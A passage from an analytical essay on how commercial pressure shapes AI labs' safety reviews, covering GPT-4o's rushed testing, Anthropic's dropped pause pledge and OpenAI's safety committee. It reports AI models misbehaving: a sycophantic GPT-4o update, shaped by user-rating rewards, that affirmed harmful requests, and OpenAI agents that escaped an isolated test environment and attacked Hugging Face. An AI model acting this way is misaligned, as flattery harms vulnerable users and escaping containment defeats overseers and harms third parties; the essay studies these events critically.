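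Microsoft also had more to gain from speed than OpenAI did, since it was trying to take search users from Google. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing. A joint board gives the more cautious partner a say, but it can do little if the other partner already has the model and doesn't wait for the board's decision.

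### What OpenAI's directors heard

OpenAI's directors sat on a separate board, which governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and relied on Altman for much of their information. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the reporter Keach Hagey, says Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors about the test in India.

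IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* gives the *New Yorker*'s version, in which Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the most controversial features had not been approved. Both versions may go back to Toner, so the second only weakly confirms the first. She has also said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. Toner told a podcast that Altman always had an innocuous explanation, such as that somebody had misinterpreted something (Fortune, 2024). Some of those explanations may have been true.

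If the allegation about the three enhancements is right, the safety board did its job and somebody misreported the result. In the similar mpox dispute at NIH, a committee reviewed the proposal, and the problem was what officials said about it later. Reviewers can prevent such misreporting with little effort by sending their findings directly to the directors.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, led to sworn testimony. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. In a recorded deposition played to the jury in May 2026, former chief technology officer Mira Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO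 Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati's answer doesn't establish that, because someone who doubts a claimed exemption can still send the model for review. David Schizer, an expert on non-profits, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was assuming that Musk's lawyer would prove the facts, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

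Several people in the courtroom had a stake in the outcome. Musk owned a competing AI company and could benefit from hindering OpenAI (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Murati now runs a competing AI company too. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to undermine a competitor (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Its lawyers got Campbell to say that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the case was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict doesn't show whether Murati was right about the lawyers.

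It should have been easy to find out whether a model was exempt. If exemptions had been valid only when the safety board granted them in writing, an executive's account of what the lawyers had said would not have mattered.

### Google's Bard

Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. The following month, Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* reported that a manager responsible for reviewing AI products had overruled a risk evaluation in which her team concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

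The manager replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the team's list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch. Both accounts could be accurate. A longer list of risks gives executives more information, but they can more easily approve a launch despite a list of risks than despite a finding that the product isn't ready.

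Bloomberg's account presents the overruling as a way of downplaying risk, while the manager's account presents it as an ordinary decision by people with the authority to make it. Calling the launch an experiment helped Google's case, because an experiment doesn't need to meet the standard for a finished product. The description may have been fair, but it came from the people who wanted to launch.

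### One week for GPT-4o

In late 2023 OpenAI announced a team and a set of procedures for testing whether its models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024, was the first big chance to use them. According to a *Washington Post* story republished by the Sun Journal, the testers compressed the evaluations into one week to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before the testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of three anonymous insiders said.

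Even the critics had expected the model to pass. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", but that the launch had been stressful and it would allow more time in future. A member of the testing team, also anonymous, said a week was enough to complete the tests but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". His team had rehearsed beforehand and booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

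The team member also described a fallback plan he had agreed on in April with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This seems a clever way to reduce the conflict of interest. If a tester found a danger, the company could still keep its launch date by releasing the earlier version, so bad news was easier to report and accept.

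However, the plan could help only if a week was long enough to find and understand a problem. OpenAI had warned its Safety Advisory Group, which receives the test results and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have limited time to analyse them. This is compression, which differs from avoidance and open downplaying because the review removes less risk even when everyone follows the procedure and scores the results honestly.

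The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that staff and outside testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation.

Automation is a reasonable answer, but it would have to speed up testing a great deal. Suppose each day of testing has a 5% chance of revealing a certain flaw. Testers would have a 95% chance of finding it in 60 days and a 30% chance in seven. To do as well in seven days as in 60, they would need a 36% chance each day, about seven times as high. Software can probably achieve that for problems that show up in answers to standard questions, but it is much less likely to help with problems that emerge only as people keep using a model.

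### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of a failed update is the most detailed public description of a company's review. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In one example from Bloomberg, relayed in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

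The problem seems to have started in training. OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This signal and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

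The update then went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers found its behaviour slightly "off" |
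| User trial | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small share of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the review. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

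OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions, even though the numbers were good. It launched the update, a decision it later said "was the wrong call".

Reasonable people could have decided to launch without more testing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that another week of testing would reveal any serious problem, that a week's use of a better model is worth 1 point, and that releasing a harmful one does 20 points of harm. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of a serious problem is above about 5%. An executive who put that chance at 10% should have waited, while one who put it at 3% should have launched. OpenAI had no test that could have shown which estimate was closer to the truth.

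The good results from the user trial may have made 3% look more plausible than it was. Training had rewarded the model for answers that users liked, and the trial measured whether users liked its answers. A flattering model would do well in such a trial, perhaps better than an honest one, so the good results were almost no evidence against sycophancy. The expert testers' discomfort was vaguer, but it was the only result in the table that suggested the model was sycophantic.

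This can involve a conflict of interest even if nobody acted in bad faith. OpenAI's revenue depends partly on users' approval, because people who like a chatbot keep using it and paying for it. The company had good measurements of that approval, which served its secondary interest, but no measurement of a risk to its primary interest. Self-serving bias could have added to the imbalance by making the testers' doubts seem less important, but the imbalance existed without it.

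OpenAI wrote this account, and an honest error is the most flattering explanation for a bad launch. Its description of the checks is fairly credible, because the company admits that it launched despite doubts from staff. The post is weaker evidence about motives. OpenAI doesn't say whether a deadline or a competitor affected the decision, so the post doesn't rule out either.

Hindsight may also distort how we judge this decision. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and the post doesn't say how many of them had felt off to a tester. Ignoring the testers was a serious mistake if they had complained only about this update, but it is usually right to ignore testers who complain about every change of tone. A company could find out which kind of testers it has by having them write down their predictions before each launch and comparing these with what happened.

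### The withdrawal and the new rule

OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it had not published the model's weights and ran the model on servers it controlled.

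Being able to undo a launch also makes a lenient review more tempting, since a mistake seems to set the company back only a few days. That reasoning is fair for an occasional wrong fact about geography, but much weaker for bad advice to someone in a mental-health crisis, who may act on it before the company notices.

In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025), an independent developer, had found that statement thin, but he compared the fuller account of May 2 to a good report on a computer outage.

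In the fuller account, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to conversations with expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly concerned malicious users, while results on problems such as deception and hallucination (inventing facts) had served more to track progress. OpenAI said it would now treat these problems, along with a model's reliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good.

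The new rule addresses the actual error by allowing testers' impressions alone to stop a launch. In April, testers had only an impression to report, and OpenAI decided that wasn't enough to stop a launch with good metrics. But OpenAI didn't say how many testers must object, how strongly, or who decides whether their concerns are serious. It still weighs those concerns against a launch it wants, and the rule will be harder to follow when a lot of money depends on the product.

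### How often reviews give way

These accounts come from leaks, testimony and one confession. They show that companies sometimes skip, discount or hurry a review, but not how often, because reviews that work and skipped reviews that nobody complains about rarely make the news. OpenAI probably features so heavily because it had a boardroom crisis, a wealthy opponent in court and former employees willing to talk. A company whose staff keep quiet could be more or less careful than OpenAI.

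The evidence about what companies choose to study is more systematic. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which they then sorted by topic. They also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to high-risk uses.

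Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on models before release, especially on testing them and making them behave as intended. Only 4% of company papers addressed high-stakes problems with models in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. Only academics still studied ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies are best placed to study the harms of their products but have financial and reputational reasons to play down those harms.

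The comparison with universities makes that explanation less certain. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet only 6% of their papers dealt with the same high-stakes problems. Part of the neglect must have another cause, and Strauss and colleagues point out that outside researchers can't get the data. By the study's counts, safety and reliability made up a somewhat larger share of the companies' papers (roughly 15–18%, depending on how one reads the totals) than of the universities' (12–13%), so the companies weren't neglecting safety in general.

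Published papers also don't fully show what a company knows, because companies increasingly keep their findings internal. If anything, the shortage of papers should therefore worry outsiders more than the company's own reviewers. But the April update shows that internal research doesn't guarantee a good review. OpenAI already had people studying emotional reliance, but their work could not inform a launch decision until somebody turned it into a test.

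## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its removal in 2026

A company can protect its reviewers from the pressure of a launch date by deciding in advance which findings will stop a launch. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in September 2023 with its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy included a promise to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company could make the world less safe.

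### The promise of 2023

The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Hanke and colleagues recommend a similar if-then commitment for biological models.

The pledge didn't depend on what rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced it, describes it as a commitment to keep risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

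The pledge was less firm than it sounded, because Anthropic could amend its own policy. One of the people responsible for the 2026 change writes in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The author concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. In the comments, readers disagreed about an older article that had described such commitments as including a delay where necessary. One commenter thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for cases where rivals weren't delaying.

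A promise that a company can rewrite may still influence its behaviour. Anthropic's published history of the policy (2026) lists small breaches in the first year, including a round of tests finished three days after the three-month limit. Reporting such a short delay suggests that the staff took the rules seriously. Anthropic then extended the limit to six months, saying this would prevent rushed tests. The change may have been sensible, but it also shows how easily a company can change a rule it has broken.

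### What replaced it

Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't lead to a catastrophe, with stricter standards for more capable models. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic introduced two documents. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for safety work. The company grades its own progress on these goals but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers of the company's models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Anthropic thus replaced a fixed rule for stopping with a published risk-benefit review. The review can account for circumstances the company didn't foresee when it wrote the rule, but it leaves much more to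 the judgement of people with a stake in the outcome.

An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two concern "highly capable" models, which in practice means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into a single year.

| Situation | Commitment | Delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
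| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

In the first situation, Anthropic says it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

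The appendix doesn't require a delay in the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless. It also doesn't require a delay for models below the "highly capable" threshold, although some of them could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against that danger.

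The standard of evidence also favours going ahead, because the commitments to delay don't apply when the evidence is poor. Companies keep unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its best judgement.

Some readers seem to have taken version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would no longer pause on its own. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. But it would have that freedom without any policy, and the 2023 promise was valuable because it limited that freedom.

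### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's case depends on three premises:

1. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards, others would carry on.
2. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, which could make the world less safe.
3. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

If all three are true, a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do could increase the total risk. Anthropic presents this as a forecast and wrote in February 2026 that the situation had not yet arisen.

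The claim that other developers would carry on if Anthropic paused is plausible but not certain. OpenAI paused some of its own training in 2026 and withheld a finished model, so at least one close rival sometimes stops. But it did so after problems with its own models, so this doesn't show that it would stop because Anthropic had.

The forecast can also help make itself true, because if every developer promises to stop only when the others do, each can wait for someone else to move first. Conditional promises can still work if developers can check on one another, and Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors could help. But that commitment applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model is careful, so a single reckless or secretive company would release Anthropic from it.

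### When a pause would increase risk

Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe depends partly on where the customers go. Let d be the share of use that moves to rivals during the pause, and let k be the risk of a rival's model compared with Anthropic's, for the same amount of use. While the pause lasts, it reduces the total risk from use of the models if

d·k < 1

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the use moves to rivals whose models are 1.5 times as risky. Then d·k is 0.9, and the pause removes a tenth of the risk that Anthropic's model would have caused. If instead 70% moves to models that are 1.8 times as risky, d·k is 1.26, and the pause adds about a quarter of that risk. Anthropic's argument can therefore be correct, but fairly small changes in two uncertain estimates reverse the conclusion. Anthropic makes both estimates, and self-serving bias would push both upwards.

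This calculation omits the main purpose of a pause, which is to make the model safer when it comes out. It also assumes that rivals continue at the same speed, but they may slow down if a competitor stops, since part of their hurry comes from fear of losing to it. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey expected to take longer over a project when they were unlikely to have a rival. Companies may respond less than scientists do, but it seems wrong to assume they wouldn't respond at all.

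### What Anthropic would lose by falling behind

Anthropic's finances suggest that it could survive a short pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand before it went public. He gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If delaying a new model cost a tenth of daily revenue, a 30-day pause would cost about $550 million, less than 0.5% of the money on hand.

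The same quarter gives some evidence of what happens when Anthropic falls behind. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models compared badly with OpenAI's for part of the year, yet quarterly revenue still grew by 45%, which was slow by the company's standards but far from ruinous.

A long pause would be much more dangerous. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, far more than it could pay without rapid growth. Those commitments strengthen the premise, but Anthropic chose to make them, and by signing contracts it can meet only by growing quickly, it made its own pauses more expensive.

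The effect on safety research depends on what the company pauses. If it delays a release, its researchers can still study the finished model, but if it stops training, they will eventually be working on older models than their rivals have. Anthropic's argument is stronger for pausing training than for delaying a release, but version 3.0 treats the two together.

Pausing could reduce or increase a company's influence. Governments and customers may pay less attention to a company that no longer has one of the best models. But a leading company that gave up hundreds of millions of dollars because it considered its own model dangerous would give regulators unusually credible evidence of the danger.

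### An interested party judging its own exemption

Anthropic has a conflict of interest in judging whether a pause would be useless, because it would lose money by pausing. Its argument could still be right, but others should check its estimates.

Anthropic seems to accept part of this. It writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and that third parties governing the whole industry would probably be the best judges of which arguments are adequate. Until such governance exists, Anthropic imposes an additional check on itself. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board of directors and an independent trust must also approve the Risk Report.

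This safeguard is useful, but it could encourage the downplaying of risk that the review is supposed to prevent. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report in which the risk is rated high but excused by pointing to rivals, while a report with a low rating needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. An executive in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

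The timing of the change is also suggestive. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research that would have required stronger precautions. It also said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". A company would be likely to act as the threshold came closer whether it wanted to escape its promise or sincerely believed the promise would soon do harm.

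Other evidence could do more to separate the two explanations:

- Anthropic could publish its estimates of d and k before each major decision, so that outsiders could later compare them with what customers and rivals did.
- Outsiders could compare what Anthropic tells customers and investors about its lead with what it says when a lead would oblige it to delay. A company that is ahead in its advertising and level with its rivals in its Risk Reports would look self-serving.
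- If careless rivals adopted strong safeguards, a sincere Anthropic should accept stricter limits on itself.
- A sincere Anthropic should also support enforceable rules for every developer, including rules that would cost it more than its competitors.

Anthropic may not be the only company to have loosened its safety commitments. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that a third-party review had found the leading AI companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. A general retreat fits both explanations, because companies may be responding to one another or each may be finding its own promises burdensome. Anthropic at least published its change and the reasons for it.

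### OpenAI's clause about riskier rivals

OpenAI had already added an exception to its safety framework in April 2025 that depends on what rivals do. If another developer creates or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

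Under this clause, OpenAI's ordinary requirements apply until a rival does something specific. Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only once it has evidence about its competitors, so OpenAI has less room to act on a mere prediction that others will be careless. OpenAI must also announce a change, which makes it harder to use the exception unnoticed.

Anthropic's version has the better decision process, because people without a financial stake must agree before the company can rely heavily on its rivals' risks. OpenAI's clause leaves the main judgement to OpenAI. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also a weak limit if the rival has almost no safeguards. If every developer had the same clause, they could all weaken their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one.

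### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

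According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warned investors in the filing that it might delay or abandon opportunities even if that hurt shareholders in the near term. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a draft with a broader warning that decisions might conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

These warnings should make a costly delay easier to defend, because investors can't easily claim they weren't told. They give less reason to expect that Anthropic will delay anything, since companies use such filings to list whatever might go wrong. Mowshowitz reads the document as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

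He also reports that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI systems improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If he is right, the capability that matters most to Anthropic's revenue also makes a model "highly capable" and can oblige the company to delay. Executives would have to decide whether a model had crossed that threshold just when the business most needed the model.

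### The share sale

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its share sale had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion and that the shares ended their first day 17% higher.

Public shareholders can't use their votes to demand faster releases. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If a majority of the founders can't agree, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

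This protects the founders from investors but not from their own financial interests. Lichtenberg reports that each owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the sale price. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4 billion. A 10% fall in the share price after a delayed release would cost each founder about $400 million and the causes they want to support four times as much. The pledge reduces the personal temptation, but it may also make it easier for a founder to believe that a higher share price is good for the world.

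On the day trading began, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment to be confident its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Unlike the commitments in the policy's appendix, this promise doesn't mention rivals. It resembles the 2023 promise, but it is a public statement with no thresholds and no procedure for checking whether the company has kept it. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators whether or not other developers do, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

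### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do about a release

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help it balance profit against its public purpose, must approve some Risk Reports. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that insulate the five trustees from any financial interest in the company. In this respect, they are much better placed than the founders to judge whether a delay is worth its financial cost.

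The trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of the board. Its influence over a particular model is more limited:

| Decision | Who makes it | The trust's part |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an ordinary Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives the decision afterwards |
| Approving a Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals' risks | The same two, with the board and the trust | Must approve |
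| Changing the Responsible Scaling Policy | Board | Gives advice |
| Choosing outside reviewers | Anthropic | Must approve the choice; can request a review |
| Choosing directors | Trust for the majority; shareholders for the rest | Elects and removes its own directors |

The trust therefore has no general veto over releases. It can approve or reject a Risk Report, but under version 3.0 Anthropic doesn't publish a new report with every model. If the company releases a much more capable model between reports, it only has to publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis.

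The board could also abolish the trust's right of approval, since it only has to consult the trust before changing the policy. The trustees could respond by replacing their directors, and the new directors could then reverse the change, stop a release or dismiss the chief executive. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit. The threat of replacing directors is powerful, but doing so is a slow and drastic way to settle a disagreement about one model. Trustees would probably do it only after a serious loss of confidence in the company's leaders.

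A vacancy can weaken even this power. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in early October, before the listing. The trust could elect four of the seven directors but had filled only three of those seats, so its directors made up half of the six serving. Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie, so in a dispute over a release he could have won against every director the trust had chosen.

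The trustees also depend on Anthropic for information. Since April 2026 the policy has required the company to brief them regularly, which helps, but they need enough expertise to question what they hear. According to Lichtenberg, the four trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look well suited to governing a company, but not to judging AI safety. Their power to request an outside review could partly make up for any lack of expertise.

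### Who can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees received a separate class of shares for this kind of purpose, which has no economic value and can vote on only a few matters. loops had found no way for shareholders to override the trust in the company's charter from shortly before the listing. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. The agreement that governs the trust was not public.

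There is a reasonable case for an override. Without it, nobody could remove trustees who had become incompetent or lost interest in safety, because the trustees choose their own successors. Requiring employees to agree also prevents the founders from acting alone, and employees may know more than anyone else about whether a model is safe.

The drawback is that founders and employees tend to own a lot of Anthropic stock. If the trust tried to stop a profitable release, the people able to overrule it would be among those who would lose the most money from the delay. Many may care enough about safety to support the trust anyway, since Anthropic has attracted staff partly through its stated mission. But the trust's lack of a financial interest in the company offers less protection if people who have one can overrule it.

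## OpenAI's safety committee and the withheld release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On paper, OpenAI has a more direct safeguard against commercial pressure than Anthropic. Its Safety and Security Committee can block any model's release, and agreements with two state attorneys general bar its directors from considering shareholders' returns when they make safety decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned launch. The public doesn't know whether the committee took part in that decision.

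### The committee and the two attorneys general

In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee an independent part of its board. From then on, the committee could delay a release until the model met certain safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. This could have left the committee, which belonged to the non-profit, with little to do. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to the plan. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, which for OpenAI means all of humanity, and California's supervises charities with assets in that state. In October 2025, both agreed not to object, on certain conditions. The business became a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is,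 and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

Unlike Anthropic's directors, OpenAI's directors may not weigh profit on questions of safety. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), they must consider only OpenAI's mission on such questions and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The conditions in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) use almost the same words. A director therefore can't openly accept a slightly higher risk because the profit would be large.

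The agreements also protect the committee:

- It stays with the non-profit and oversees safety in both the development and the release of models.
- It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- A contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety.
- Its chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the corporation, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

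OpenAI would have more trouble dropping these terms than Anthropic had dropping its promise to pause. OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

### Gaps in the agreements

The ban on considering profit covers "safety and security issues", so someone must first decide that an issue belongs in that category. Any matter the committee decides automatically does, but a launch date might not, even if it leaves testers only a week, as GPT-4o's did in 2024.

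The ban also applies to directors' reasons, which outsiders can't observe. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Without mentioning shareholders, a director who wants a quick release can argue, perhaps sincerely, that people will benefit sooner or that the revenue will pay for safety research.

*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that had criticised the original plan, calls the result a substantial improvement but points out several weaknesses. All but one of the same people sat on the boards of both the non-profit and the corporation, and the agreements required only two of the non-profit's directors to be off the corporation's board within a year. The non-profit can dismiss the corporation's directors, but that power means less if its own directors would have to dismiss themselves. A document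 that apparently describes the committee's earlier powers was not public.

The non-profit has a financial interest too. It received 26% of the corporation, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The stake implies a company value of about $500 billion, so the warrant would require a value of about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain warns that this interest could bias the committee towards speed. The conflict is milder than that of Anthropic's founders because the money would go to charity, not to the directors, but Anthropic's trustees don't have even this interest.

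### The chief executive's removal in 2023

Any power to stop OpenAI's leaders must also remain in place after it is used. In November 2023, the non-profit's directors dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The episode set off the company's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company's plan would have abolished the power the directors had used to dismiss Altman, which was the strongest they had.

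This history explains much of the scepticism about the 2025 agreements. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors arguably tried to in 2023, but failed because staff and investors didn't cooperate.

Halting one model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and employees would probably accept a few weeks' delay without threatening to resign. The committee can also halt models repeatedly. But a halt still costs employees and investors money, and directors who remember the 2023 dismissal may hesitate to impose a long one.

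### From the July attack to the September decision

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

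Stopping a release could not have prevented the attack, which came from inside a test. OpenAI therefore restricted research as well as launches. It first paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. In August, it put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). OpenAI wrote that its stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

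Amelia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, said researchers would have to wait as long as it took to meet the new requirements (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The wait gives researchers who want to get back to work a reason to help build the safeguards, but also a reason to declare them finished too soon.

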